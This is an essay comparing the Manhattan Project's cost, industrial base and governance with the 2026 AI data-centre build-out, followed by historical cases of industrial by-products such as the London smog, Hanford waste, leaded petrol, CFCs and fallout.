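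People already lived at Oak Ridge when the Army chose it, and the site was close to a large supply of electricity. About ten years earlier, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, had started damming the region's rivers for power. According to Rockwell, some families who had lost their land to the dams had resettled in the valley, and the Army made them move again. Oak Ridge alone came to use about 1 per cent of the electricity produced in the United States, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club. A country without such dams would have had to build them before it could start on the bomb.

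The Army needed an industrial company to build and run the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took over the project in September 1942, wanted the chemical firm DuPont and appealed to its managers' patriotism. They resisted without quite refusing, and told him that DuPont could mass-produce plutonium by 1945 at best, and that the chances were low. On 1 December 1942, the day before the Chicago reactor first worked, Groves told the company to start design and construction anyway.

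Groves also skipped the pilot plant, the small trial version that manufacturers normally build to find faults before committing to a full-sized one. Gosling says this violated all manufacturing practice and led to shutdowns and endless troubleshooting. The approach worked partly because DuPont's engineers were cautious despite the rushed schedule. The first Hanford reactor lost power soon after it started, because fission was producing xenon, a gas that absorbed neutrons. In an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project, the historian Robert Norris said a smaller reactor might never have overcome this problem. Groves and DuPont had allowed a margin for unforeseen problems, and it was enough. By Norris's count, Hanford had about 500 buildings to support the reactors and the chemical plants that extracted the plutonium. The extraction also left large amounts of radioactive waste.

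Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the bombs, is the most famous of the three sites and was by far the cheapest. By the usual accounting, it took about 4 per cent of the money spent to the end of 1945, while Oak Ridge and Hanford together took more than four fifths. The historian Richard Rhodes complained in a 2018 interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the project was "fading into myth", and that people had forgotten the huge factories and remembered Los Alamos as the only site.

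The design work had a small budget, but it was difficult and essential. In mid-1944, physicists discovered that Hanford's plutonium would not work in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned. John Manley, one of the leaders at Los Alamos, later said that the choice was to find another way of assembling the plutonium or to write off everything invested in Hanford. The laboratory's historian, David Hawkins, wrote that at that time no experimental result gave good reason to think a plutonium bomb was possible at all. The project could therefore have failed for lack of material or, even with plenty of it, for lack of a workable design.

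Besides DuPont, the project depended on many other existing firms. An engineer from Standard Oil ran the early planning for production. Two chemical companies made the uranium compound needed for the separation experiments. 1,200 tons of high-grade uranium ore was already in storage on Staten Island. Groves's deputy, General Kenneth Nichols, had secured the first agreements with DuPont and the engineering firm Stone & Webster. He stressed the importance of industry in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Kenneth Nichols’s Interview*, recorded in 1965. Garrett Graff, who compiled an oral history from nearly 500 participants, wrote in Air Mail that the project's success owed as much to American economic might as to the physicists.

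Other countries' experience supports Graff. British physicists did much of the theoretical work that persuaded the Americans a bomb was possible, but Britain could not spare the resources to build one while fighting for survival. Japan had several cyclotrons but was short of nearly everything else. Germany, where chemists discovered fission, had a large chemical industry, so lack of industry alone can't explain its failure. Gosling blames the German government's inability to settle on a coherent strategy.

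### What it cost, and whether America became a factory

The US government's first outlay, in February 1940, was only $6,000, for work on a chain reaction in graphite and uranium. In late 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50 million to $100 million. In December 1942 Roosevelt approved $500 million. The project eventually cost $2.2 billion, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a comparison written for Congress. An early official estimate was $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The final cost was about fifteen times that, though it covered two more years.

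Stine converts the Manhattan Project's total cost to $22 billion in 2008 dollars. American prices have risen by roughly half since 2008, so that is about $33 billion in 2026 dollars. In its most expensive year, the project took 0.4 per cent of US GDP and 1 per cent of federal spending. The Apollo programme also peaked at 0.4 per cent of GDP, but it lasted fourteen years and cost more than four times as much.

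The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, but more than that took part, because workers left and were replaced throughout the war. The Veterans Breakfast Club puts the total at some 500,000, or almost 1 per cent of the civilian labour force. That estimate comes from a weaker source than the spending figures do, but a total several times the peak is plausible for remote construction sites with high turnover.

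Popular histories often sum up the scale of the Manhattan Project with a remark by the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. The best available source is Edward Teller, in *A negative influence by Bohr and working in secret*, recorded in June 1996. Teller recalled Bohr telling him, Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and others at a meeting that they could not get enough uranium-235 for a bomb "unless you wanted to turn the whole country into a factory". *The Committee on Uranium, 1939*, a set of teaching materials, dates the remark to early 1939 and gives the wording as "one huge factory", citing Rhodes's history of the bomb.

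According to Science Musings' *Our family album of the bomb*, when Bohr came to Los Alamos later in the war, Teller was about to remind him of his scepticism, but Bohr spoke first and said, "You have done just that." Both conversations were with Teller, so the whole anecdote may rest on his memory. That makes him a better source than most for a famous quotation, but he was speaking more than half a century later, so the gist is more reliable than the exact words.

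Bohr was right that a bomb would need an industry, and right about the reason, but his claim, taken literally, greatly overstated how large that industry had to be. At its peak the project used 0.4 per cent of the American economy, during a war that was already absorbing a large part of it. Bohr also could not have allowed for plutonium, which chemists first identified in 1941. The bomb required a small part of a very large industrial economy, so the United States could build one and still supply its armies on two fronts.

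### The AI build-out by the same measures

The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) observes in *Financing the AI Buildout* that people usually describe AI as an intangible revolution, although its near-term economic effects are "strikingly physical". Companies train and run AI models in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips that need power, cooling and networks. Like the Manhattan Project, the build-out relies on industries that already existed. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70 per cent of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Some people see the chips as a point of control because so few companies supply them.

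Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spend the most. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that for 2026 Amazon expects capital spending of $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These add up to $740 billion. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, could bring the total to $828 billion. At $740 billion a year, the first four companies would spend as much as the entire Manhattan Project cost, in 2026 money, in about sixteen days.

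That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the American economy is far larger than it was in the 1940s. Share of GDP is a fairer measure. US GDP was a little over $31 trillion a year at the end of 2025. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives an annual growth rate of 6.2 per cent in current dollars for the third quarter, so $32 trillion is a reasonable round figure for 2026. $740 billion is 2.3 per cent of that, nearly six times the Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4 per cent. An error of a trillion dollars in GDP would change the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

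The larger uncertainty is in the $740 billion. It is worldwide spending, so some of it pays for data centres outside the United States. Several of the figures behind it are the top of a range. It also includes spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and delivery equipment. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve research note *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, warn that the level of company spending is hard to interpret for this reason. They add that technology companies' capital spending may also understate the build-out, because they increasingly lease data centres that other firms have built.

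Nobody publishes the exact share that is both for AI and in the United States, but the answer depends heavily on it.

| Part of the $740 billion counted | Amount | Share of US GDP | Compared with the Manhattan Project's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $740 billion | 2.3% | 5.8 times |
| Three quarters | $555 billion | 1.7% | 4.3 times |
| Half | $370 billion | 1.2% | 2.9 times |
| One sixth | $123 billion | 0.4% | about the same |

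The AI build-out would match the Manhattan Project's share of the American economy only if about five sixths of the four companies' spending were for something other than AI. That is very unlikely, since the companies describe AI as their main reason for building. The build-out almost certainly takes a larger share of the American economy than the bomb did, and probably one several times larger. Because the companies' spending is worldwide, the world economy is a better comparison, and their total is about 0.6 per cent of its roughly $120 trillion.

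Other published percentages measure different things. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4 per cent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). That category includes every business's ordinary office computers and accounting software, so it is not a measure of AI spending. The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so Soto and colleagues estimate its contribution to growth by combining several categories and subtracting imports, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. The result varies a lot from quarter to quarter.

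Spending figures also understate how fast compute is growing, because the cost of a given amount of computing power on leading AI chips has fallen steeply for years. Electricity is a simpler comparison. Oak Ridge used about 1 per cent of American electricity during the war. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that American data centres used about 4 per cent in 2023, before much of the current building. AI accounted for only part of that, since the data centres also ran websites, video and business software.

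The Manhattan Project's spending peaked and then fell rapidly, as Apollo's did. Spending on the AI build-out has not yet peaked. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

### What the money is for, and who is waiting for it back

The Manhattan Project had one product, which Robert Serber described to the new scientists at Los Alamos as "a practical military weapon in the form of a bomb". Everyone in charge could judge a proposal by whether it brought that bomb closer, and Groves did. He funded rival ways of producing fissile material at the same time because nobody could tell which would succeed, and he and the project's other leaders cancelled the centrifuge when it fell behind. They could also tell when they had finished, because the Trinity test would show whether the bomb worked.

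Stine uses this clarity to explain why the Manhattan Project is a poor model for some other large programmes. She compares it with federal energy technology research, which has cost more in total but which people generally regard as less successful. The bomb had a single goal, and the government was its only customer. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its results had to compete in a market. On both of her criteria, AI is closer to energy research. Companies are building data centres for coding assistants, search engines, drug discovery, advertising and many services that do not exist yet. No single authority can cancel the least promising approach, and no test will show that the work is complete.

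The lack of a fixed goal also has an advantage. If one use of AI disappoints, data centre owners can use the same chips for another. An AI company can therefore fail at its original aim and still recover part of its investment, provided somebody wants to buy the computing power. Hanford's reactors had no comparable second market during the war.

Groves never had to worry about customers. In February 1944 congressional leaders who knew almost nothing about the project gave the War Department what Stine calls essentially a "blank check". DuPont took on Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. If the bomb had failed, taxpayers would have lost the money and Groves would have faced hostile questions, but no bank or pension fund would have been in danger.

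AI companies need revenue soon. Of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total, all but Microsoft spent more cash on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. Microsoft is close to doing the same, since its operations generated almost $183 billion in its latest financial year and it expects to invest $170 billion in 2026. Hong (2026), *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data centres need to earn a cumulative $8.5 trillion through 2030 but will earn no more than $3.6 trillion. The forecast depends heavily on how much people will use AI and what they will pay for it, but even an error of a trillion dollars or two would leave a large gap.

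The risk also extends well beyond the technology companies. According to Columbia Business School's account of Van Nieuwerburgh's work, pension funds, infrastructure investors and special financing vehicles increasingly own claims on the data centres. Some firms are exploring ways to lease out AI chips and sell the income to investors, as others do with aircraft. This financing lets the build-out grow faster than the companies' own finances would allow. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that it shifts the risk without reducing it, and makes it harder to see who would bear the losses.

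Secrecy made Groves's position possible. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about the project or visiting its sites, and many of its own workers learned what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Gosling calls the secrecy a blessing in disguise, since it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. The lawyer Herbert Marks, in a remark that Reed also collected, likened the project to an independent country that had aircraft, factories and "thousands of secrets".

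AI companies also keep secrets, especially about how they train their models. But they have to sell their products to as many people as possible, and the big spenders are listed companies that must publish their accounts every quarter. Outsiders can therefore work out the build-out's share of GDP while it is still going on. In 1944 hardly anyone outside the Manhattan Project could have made the same calculation for the bomb. Investors learn an AI company's total capital spending, but not how much of it goes to training new models or, before release, what those models can do.

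### Tooze on the cost of stopping

The historian Adam Tooze (2026) considers these financial differences decisive. In *Against historic normalization* and the Financial Times, he argued in October 2026 that the AI race is not a repeat of the Manhattan Project because their "political economy" differs. He contrasts the bomb's makers, who wrestled with their consciences inside a government programme, with an AI industry that runs on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He also suspects that people choose the nuclear comparison because it is comforting. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, so the comparison implies that AI will turn out all right too.

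His most specific point comes from a colleague, Esteban Actis, who wrote that stopping the Manhattan Project in 1942 would have had no noticeable effect on the US economy. Actis argued that stopping the AI boom in 2026 would make the economy collapse, so nobody has an incentive to do it. Tooze similarly says that winding down the bomb project would not have caused a massive stock market crash.

The claim that ending the Manhattan Project in 1942 would have done little harm to the economy is almost certainly right. The project was small relative to the economy, and the government was paying for it. Investors did not know it existed, so they could not have sold shares in response to its ending. The workers and materials would have gone to other war production, which was short of both.

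The claim about 2026 is harder to judge. Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of US growth in the first half of 2025. But he added that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries might have made up about half of the lost growth. Imports also limit the loss, since a company that cancels an order for foreign servers reduces foreign output more than American output. If the four companies stopped all their capital spending at once, including spending unrelated to AI, the direct loss could be at most about 2.3 per cent of GDP. That is close to the fall in US output in 2009, so it would be a serious recession, but not a collapse unless a financial crisis accompanied it.

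A financial crisis is possible. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if the technology companies sneeze, "the rest of the market would catch pneumonia". On 30 October 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology, lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of weak guidance from the chipmaker Intel and partly because investors feared that companies were spending too much on AI. That fear complicates Tooze's argument, because a company that cut back could please some of its shareholders, at least if its rivals did the same. Financial pressure can therefore encourage restraint as well as expansion, although a sudden halt ordered by the government would be different from a gradual cut that companies chose for themselves.

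Tooze's argument still holds in a more modest form. Anyone who wanted to stop the bomb had to persuade a president and a few officials, but stopping the AI build-out would also mean dealing with shareholders, lenders, pension savers and a government that would face voters in a recession. Private investors hoping for a return also paid for Britain's railways in the 1840s, so AI is closer to industrialisation than to the bomb, at least in its financing.

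### Official calls for an AI Manhattan Project

American officials have used the Manhattan Project as a model for AI development. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) quotes this as an example of nuclear analogies leading AI policy astray. She also cites US Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

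Wright was visiting the national laboratory at Oak Ridge at the time. The Manhattan Project is part of his department's history. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the project's work, and the commission's responsibilities passed through another agency to the new Department of Energy in 1977. The department still runs the laboratories at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, which have some of the country's most powerful supercomputers. In a November 2025 executive order launching the Genesis Mission, President Trump also described the effort as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. He directed the department to bring the national laboratories' computers and scientific data together in a platform for AI-assisted research.

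These officials mean different things. Wright was describing a race that private companies were already running. The Genesis Mission is a government programme, but its purpose is to speed up science in general, and an executive order cannot provide new money without Congress. Only the commission proposed something like the Manhattan Project, in which the state sets out to obtain a particular capability before a rival does.

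Even that proposal would meet very different conditions. In 1942 no private company was trying to build a bomb, so without federal money there would have been no plants. A government programme that took the same share of GDP today, 0.4 per cent, would spend about $130 billion a year, which is less than Meta alone may invest in 2026. The state could add mainly the powers Groves had besides money: first claim on scarce materials, the power to impose secrecy, and authority over every group working on the problem. To use that authority as he did, officials would need a goal as definite as his. The commission named artificial general intelligence as the goal, but experts disagree about what would count as having it, and the programme would have no equivalent of the Trinity test to show that it had succeeded.

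## How industrial and scientific expansion produced dangerous by-products

The Manhattan Project built its bombs in three years, but the US government expects to be cleaning up radioactive waste at Hanford into the 2080s. The plants there produced the waste while making plutonium for the Trinity and Nagasaki bombs. Like smoke from a coal fire, this waste was a harm from production, whereas leaded petrol and the gases that thinned the ozone layer did their harm through ordinary use. In other cases, industries developed for peaceful purposes gave armies a weapon they could not otherwise have had.

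### Coal smoke in London

Burning coal releases soot and sulphur dioxide. Londoners had lived with both for centuries, and in 1661 the diarist John Evelyn published a pamphlet urging the king to move the smokiest trades out of the city. On most days, wind and rising air carried much of the smoke away.

In early December 1952, a cold snap led Londoners to burn more coal than usual, as Burston (2022) recounts in *Date with history*. On 5 December the wind dropped, and a layer of warmer air settled over the cold air in the streets. Smoke rises only while it is warmer than the surrounding air, so the warm layer trapped it near the ground. Davis, in *The Great Smog*, describes the fumes of a million chimneys hanging over the city. They did not clear until 9 December.

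Deaths in London rose from about 945 in the week before the smog to 2,484 in the week it struck. Most early estimates put the total at 3,000 to 4,000. Deaths then stayed high through January and February, which officials blamed on influenza. Bell and Davis (2001) reexamined the records, found that pollution during the smog had reached 5 to 19 times the limits in force when they wrote, and estimated about 12,000 excess deaths from December to February. They rejected influenza as the full explanation because, to account for most of the later deaths, it would have had to infect people at about four times the rate one London medical practice recorded that winter and kill twice the usual share of them. The higher estimate is therefore better, although some of the later deaths may have come from London's ordinary winter pollution rather than the five days of smog.

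The Clean Air Act followed in 1956. According to *A chronology of global air quality*, it began as a bill from a back-bench member of Parliament, Gerald Nabarro, while ministers were more concerned with housing and industrial growth. Smoke and sulphur dioxide in the cities then fell a great deal, partly because electricity companies closed urban power stations and built larger ones in the countryside. The new stations' tall chimneys kept the sulphur out of city streets but spread it further, and some fell as acid rain in other countries.

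Smoke from a home fire could count as either a by-product of production or a harm from use, because the household is producing heat but also using coal as the merchant intended. The distinction is clearer for a factory or power station, whose customers do not use the coal themselves.

### Radioactive waste at Hanford

Extracting plutonium at Hanford left a liquid that contained highly radioactive material and the chemicals used in the process. The engineers knew it was dangerous and stored it in underground tanks, which they regarded as temporary. Hanford kept making plutonium until the late 1980s, so most of the waste dates from the Cold War.

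According to the Government Accountability Office's *Hanford Cleanup* (2026), an audit for Congress, 177 tanks at Hanford hold about 55 million gallons (208 million litres) of waste, enough to fill some 80 Olympic swimming pools. Some of it has settled into a sludge as thick as peanut butter. The Department of Energy assumes that 12 tanks in one group of 43 older ones are leaking.

The department's main plan is to seal the waste in glass. It began in 2025 with the less radioactive waste, but the plant can handle only about 60 per cent of it. The department intends to mix some of the rest into a material like concrete. The facility for the most radioactive sludge is still being designed and built. Turning one gallon of waste into glass also creates one to three gallons of secondary waste. In August 2026 workers finished emptying their 24th tank, as Seattle DJC reported in *Hanford completes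 24th tank waste retrieval* (2026).

The department estimates that finishing the clean-up will cost $364 billion to $589 billion, with active work until 2086. It had already spent $65 billion by April 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE report says Hanford cleanup costs $72 billion above 2022 estimate*. The remaining cost is 11 to 18 times the cost of the entire Manhattan Project in 2026 dollars. The comparison is rough because the estimate covers six decades of future spending on four decades of waste, but it shows how little of the cost of plutonium appeared in Groves's accounts.

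The estimate is also unstable. Three years earlier the range was $300 billion to $641 billion, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Cost to finish cleaning up Hanford site could exceed $589 billion*. The upper figure has since fallen, while the lower one has risen by a fifth. GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (2026) estimates that cleaning up all the federal nuclear sites could cost up to $840 billion and continue until 2100. It attributes part of the delay to disputes between regulators and to requirements that nobody can meet.

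### Leaded petrol

Early car engines were prone to knock, in which some of the fuel burns at the wrong moment. Knock limited how far engineers could compress the fuel, and so how much power they could get from it. In December 1921 researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Ohio added tetraethyl lead to the fuel of a test engine, which ran more quietly and gave more power. The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* describes how the company then hurried the fuel to market as "Ethyl", a name that didn't mention lead. It went on sale in February 1923.

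Doctors had long known that lead was a poison. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) shows that warnings about adding it to petrol came before the first sale. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that leaded petrol was "a serious menace to the public health", and that lead dust would probably collect along busy streets. An official there proposed experiments, but the head of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. The Surgeon General asked DuPont, General Motors's partner, whether it had considered the danger. Thomas Midgley, who had led the research at General Motors, replied that the question had received serious thought but that nobody had collected experimental data.

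General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to investigate. By the summer of 1924 the contract gave the new Ethyl Corporation the right to approve the results before publication. In late October, five of the 49 workers at a tetraethyl lead plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died, and 35 others developed tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. New York City and many other places banned the fuel. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau released preliminary findings that the exhaust was no danger to the public.

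The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, where a representative of the Ethyl Corporation described the additive as an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Midgley blamed the deaths on careless workers. Alice Hamilton, a leading expert on industrial poisons, thought the danger to the public was more serious. A company could control conditions in a factory, she said, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" Harm from a product's use is hard to manage because so many people are exposed. Bayway had 49 workers and a supervisor, but leaded petrol would eventually be used around the world.

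The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales while a committee of scientists studied 252 men, including drivers and garage workers in two Ohio cities. After seven months the committee found no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that years of wider use might cause chronic disease that its short study could not detect, and urged Congress to pay for further research. The government never did that research. Scientists paid by the industry did most of the later work and for decades reported little to worry about.

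In April 1925, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning from leaded petrol would come on "so insidiously" that the fuel would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed, as Mielke (2018) recounts in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. He also thought that 999 doctors in a thousand would fail to recognise a mild case. A doctor seeing one patient at a time had little chance of finding the harm, though a large study over many years might have found it.

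Better instruments helped scientists uncover the danger of lead. Before the 1940s, chemists could not measure the small amounts of lead that mattered. The physicist Alfred Nier improved the mass spectrometer, a device that sorts atoms by weight, and the Manhattan Project used his instruments in its work on uranium. The geochemist Clair Patterson later used the same kind of instrument to measure lead in the environment and in living things. In 1979 Herbert Needleman found that children with more lead in their milk teeth did worse at school.

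By the early 1970s American cars were emitting about 200,000 tons of lead a year, close to a kilogram for every person in the country. The new Environmental Protection Agency required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel for new cars, because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to fit to reduce other pollution. In December 1973 it also limited lead in petrol on health grounds, because lead was reaching children through dirt and dust.

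In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) describe drafting the health rule on lead in petrol. Many public health scientists opposed the rule, some because they feared it would draw attention away from lead paint. Industry witnesses warned that it could endanger as many as 50 refineries. In the end, one small, old refinery closed, purportedly because of the rule. Bridbord and Hanson admit that catalytic converters would have removed most of the lead eventually, as people replaced their cars. But they argue that the rule sped this up and gave countries that didn't require converters a reason to act. Although they are describing their own work, the argument is sound, because countries without that requirement later accounted for most of the world's remaining leaded petrol.

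As lead was removed from petrol, the share of American children aged one to five with at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from nearly 80 per cent in the late 1970s to under 5 per cent in the early 1990s. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reviewed measurements from around the world and found that blood lead fell in every country examined after lead came out of petrol. Other changes, such as bans on lead in household paint, also helped, but the timing points to petrol as the main cause. *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* (Cerling, Fernandez and Smith, 2026) compared current hair from a small group of Salt Lake City area residents with samples their families had kept from their childhoods. Lead levels had fallen about a hundredfold since the 1970s, though two large smelters nearby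 had also closed.

Childhood exposure to leaded petrol lowered the combined IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points, according to an estimate by McFarland and colleagues cited in *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*. That averages between two and three points per person, but people who were children around 1970 lost far more than those born after 1990.

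Poorer countries were the last to stop using leaded petrol. In the early 2000s, 117 countries still used it, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Algeria, the last to sell it for cars, ran out in July 2021, almost a century after the test in Ohio. The UN Environment Programme estimated that ending its use prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year, as DW reported in *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021). Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

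### Chlorofluorocarbons

Midgley also led the work on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Early refrigerators used gases that were poisonous or flammable, and leaks had killed people in their homes. In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues found that CFCs could do the same job without either danger. He demonstrated this to chemists in 1930 by breathing in some of the gas and using it to blow out a candle. Manufacturers later put CFCs in spray cans, air conditioners and foam.

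Midgley had given a similar performance after the Bayway deaths, when he washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters. That was reckless and misleading, because he had recently taken a long holiday to recover from lead poisoning. His claim about CFCs was correct, however, because small amounts of the gas are nearly harmless to breathe.

The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen let them do damage elsewhere. Because almost nothing near the ground breaks them down, they drift up to the stratosphere, where the ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

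Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom released from a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) is not used up when it destroys ozone, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the danger in 1974 from laboratory chemistry, before anyone had seen the ozone layer thin. Several countries banned CFCs in most spray cans, but manufacturers disputed the theory and other uses grew. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone above a British station in Antarctica had fallen by more than a third.

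Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which every country has since joined. Rich countries stopped producing CFCs for most purposes by 1996, and poorer ones by 2010. The world has phased out over 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to Geographical. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, and IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations, says the original measures may prevent up to 1°C of warming by 2050. It also reports that governments are still arguing over gaps between the emissions countries report and those measured in the air.

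Recovery is slow because CFCs last for decades. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by around 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The next assessment is due at the end of 2026. Ozone loss in a single year is a poor guide to long-term recovery. WMO (2026) reports that the greatest loss over the Antarctic in 2025 was 36.7 million tons, more than a quarter below the average for 1990 to 2010. The loss was greater in 2026, and NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributes the increase to the weather.

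Angrand and colleagues are unfair to the people who introduced CFCs when they call the chemicals "the same error" as leaded petrol, in that society adopted a promising technology without regard for its possible consequences. General Motors sold leaded petrol against the advice of experts, although lead was a known poison. Its chemists tested CFCs for the dangers refrigerators were known to pose and found them much safer. More caution could have kept lead out of petrol, but no one in 1930 knew enough about the stratosphere to object to CFCs, and finding the problem took about forty more years of atmospheric chemistry.

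### Ammonia and chlorine in the First World War

Plants need nitrogen, and most explosives are made with it. Nitrogen gas makes up most of the air, but neither farmers nor chemists could use it directly. Before 1914, both farming and armaments depended heavily on nitrate shipped from the deserts of Chile. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that the supply would run out and that hunger would follow unless chemists learned to use the nitrogen in the air.

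Fritz Haber showed in 1909 that he could make ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the German chemical firm BASF, adapted the method for industrial production, and the first factory opened at Oppau in 1913 to make fertiliser. A year later Germany was at war, and the British navy cut off Germany's supply of Chilean nitrate. German generals had planned for a short war and had only months of supplies. Bosch promised the government that he would convert ammonia into the nitrates needed for explosives, and by May 1915 Oppau was supplying them in quantity. Without them, Germany would probably have run short of ammunition long before 1918.

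The Haber-Bosch process prolonged the First World War, but its benefit was even larger. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that fertiliser made with it fed nearly half the people then alive. The fertiliser has also done harm outside war. In 1921 a store of it exploded at Oppau and killed more than 500 people, and runoff from fields still feeds algae that use up the oxygen in rivers and coastal seas. The process therefore caused harm through production, use and war, and preventing one of these harms would not have prevented the others.

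Chlorine needed even less adaptation. German companies already made it in bulk for bleach and dyes, and in 1908 the water company in Jersey City began using a chlorine compound to disinfect the public supply. On 22 April 1915, under Haber's supervision, German troops released more than 150 tonnes of chlorine towards French and Algerian soldiers near Ypres in Belgium. Many historians now estimate that around a thousand died. The Allies reported 5,000 deaths, a figure that later historians, including Haber's son Ludwig, considered much too high. Both sides then developed worse gases. By the usual estimate, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the war, roughly 1 per cent of the military dead.

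### Was the atomic bomb a by-product?

The bomb was the Manhattan Project's entire purpose, so it was not a by-product of the project.

If the starting point is nuclear physics before 1939, the atomic bomb was an unintended result of earlier science and industry. When Hahn and Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons, they were trying to identify the elements that formed, and they didn't expect the nucleus to split. The industrial resources used for the bomb also had other purposes. The Tennessee Valley Authority built its dams partly to control floods, and the best uranium ore came from a Congo mine that a Belgian firm had opened to get radium, which doctors used to treat cancer.

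Some people foresaw the atomic bomb, even though it was not the purpose of nuclear physics. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. In 1933, Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction soon after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine". He later assigned a patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

The term "by-product" could cover every weapon, even a spear as a by-product of carpentry, so it matters how much further work each weapon required. At Ypres, the German army used a gas that factories were already selling, and went from proposal to attack in a few months. Bosch's company needed new equipment to make nitrates from ammonia, but supplied them in well under a year. The bomb took three years and required separation plants and reactors that nobody had needed before. Physics had shown that a bomb might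 be possible, but peaceful industry had not come close to producing one. The bomb is therefore an enabled weapon, and calling it a by-product of science leaves out the enormous additional effort it took between 1942 and 1945.

Weapons also differ from smoke and lead because their harm is deliberate. Drivers who bought leaded petrol spread lead whether or not they knew it, and no car company wanted lead in children's blood. Someone has to decide to build a weapon and someone has to decide to use it, which in principle gives people more chances to stop. But people who want a weapon want the harm it does, at least as a threat. Proof that it is dangerous therefore won't persuade them to give it up, though similar proof might persuade a refrigerator company to change its gas.

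### Fallout

Besides the waste at Hanford, the bomb produced fallout, the radioactive fragments from a nuclear explosion that wind can carry hundreds of miles before they fall to the ground. Between 1951 and 1962 the United States exploded about a hundred bombs in the open air in Nevada. Some of the fallout was iodine-131. Cows ate it with the grass and passed it into their milk, and it collected in the thyroid glands of people who drank the milk. Children were most at risk because they drank more milk and had smaller thyroids.

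In 2006, Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land of the US National Cancer Institute estimated in *American Scientist* that iodine-131 in fallout from the Nevada tests would eventually cause about 49,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer among Americans alive at the time, with a plausible range of 11,300 to 212,000. Most people survive thyroid cancer, so deaths would be far fewer. The range is wide because scientists had to reconstruct doses from weather records and old measurements, and because nobody can tell which cancers the fallout caused.

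Estimates for the whole world are less certain still. In 1991 International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a group that campaigns for disarmament, calculated that fallout from all open-air tests would cause about 430,000 cancer deaths by 2000. If that figure is roughly right, testing the bomb killed more people than the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, even by the higher estimate for those cities. The group assumed that harm is proportional to dose, even at very low doses. This assumption is common in radiation safety, but researchers can't check it directly at such low levels.

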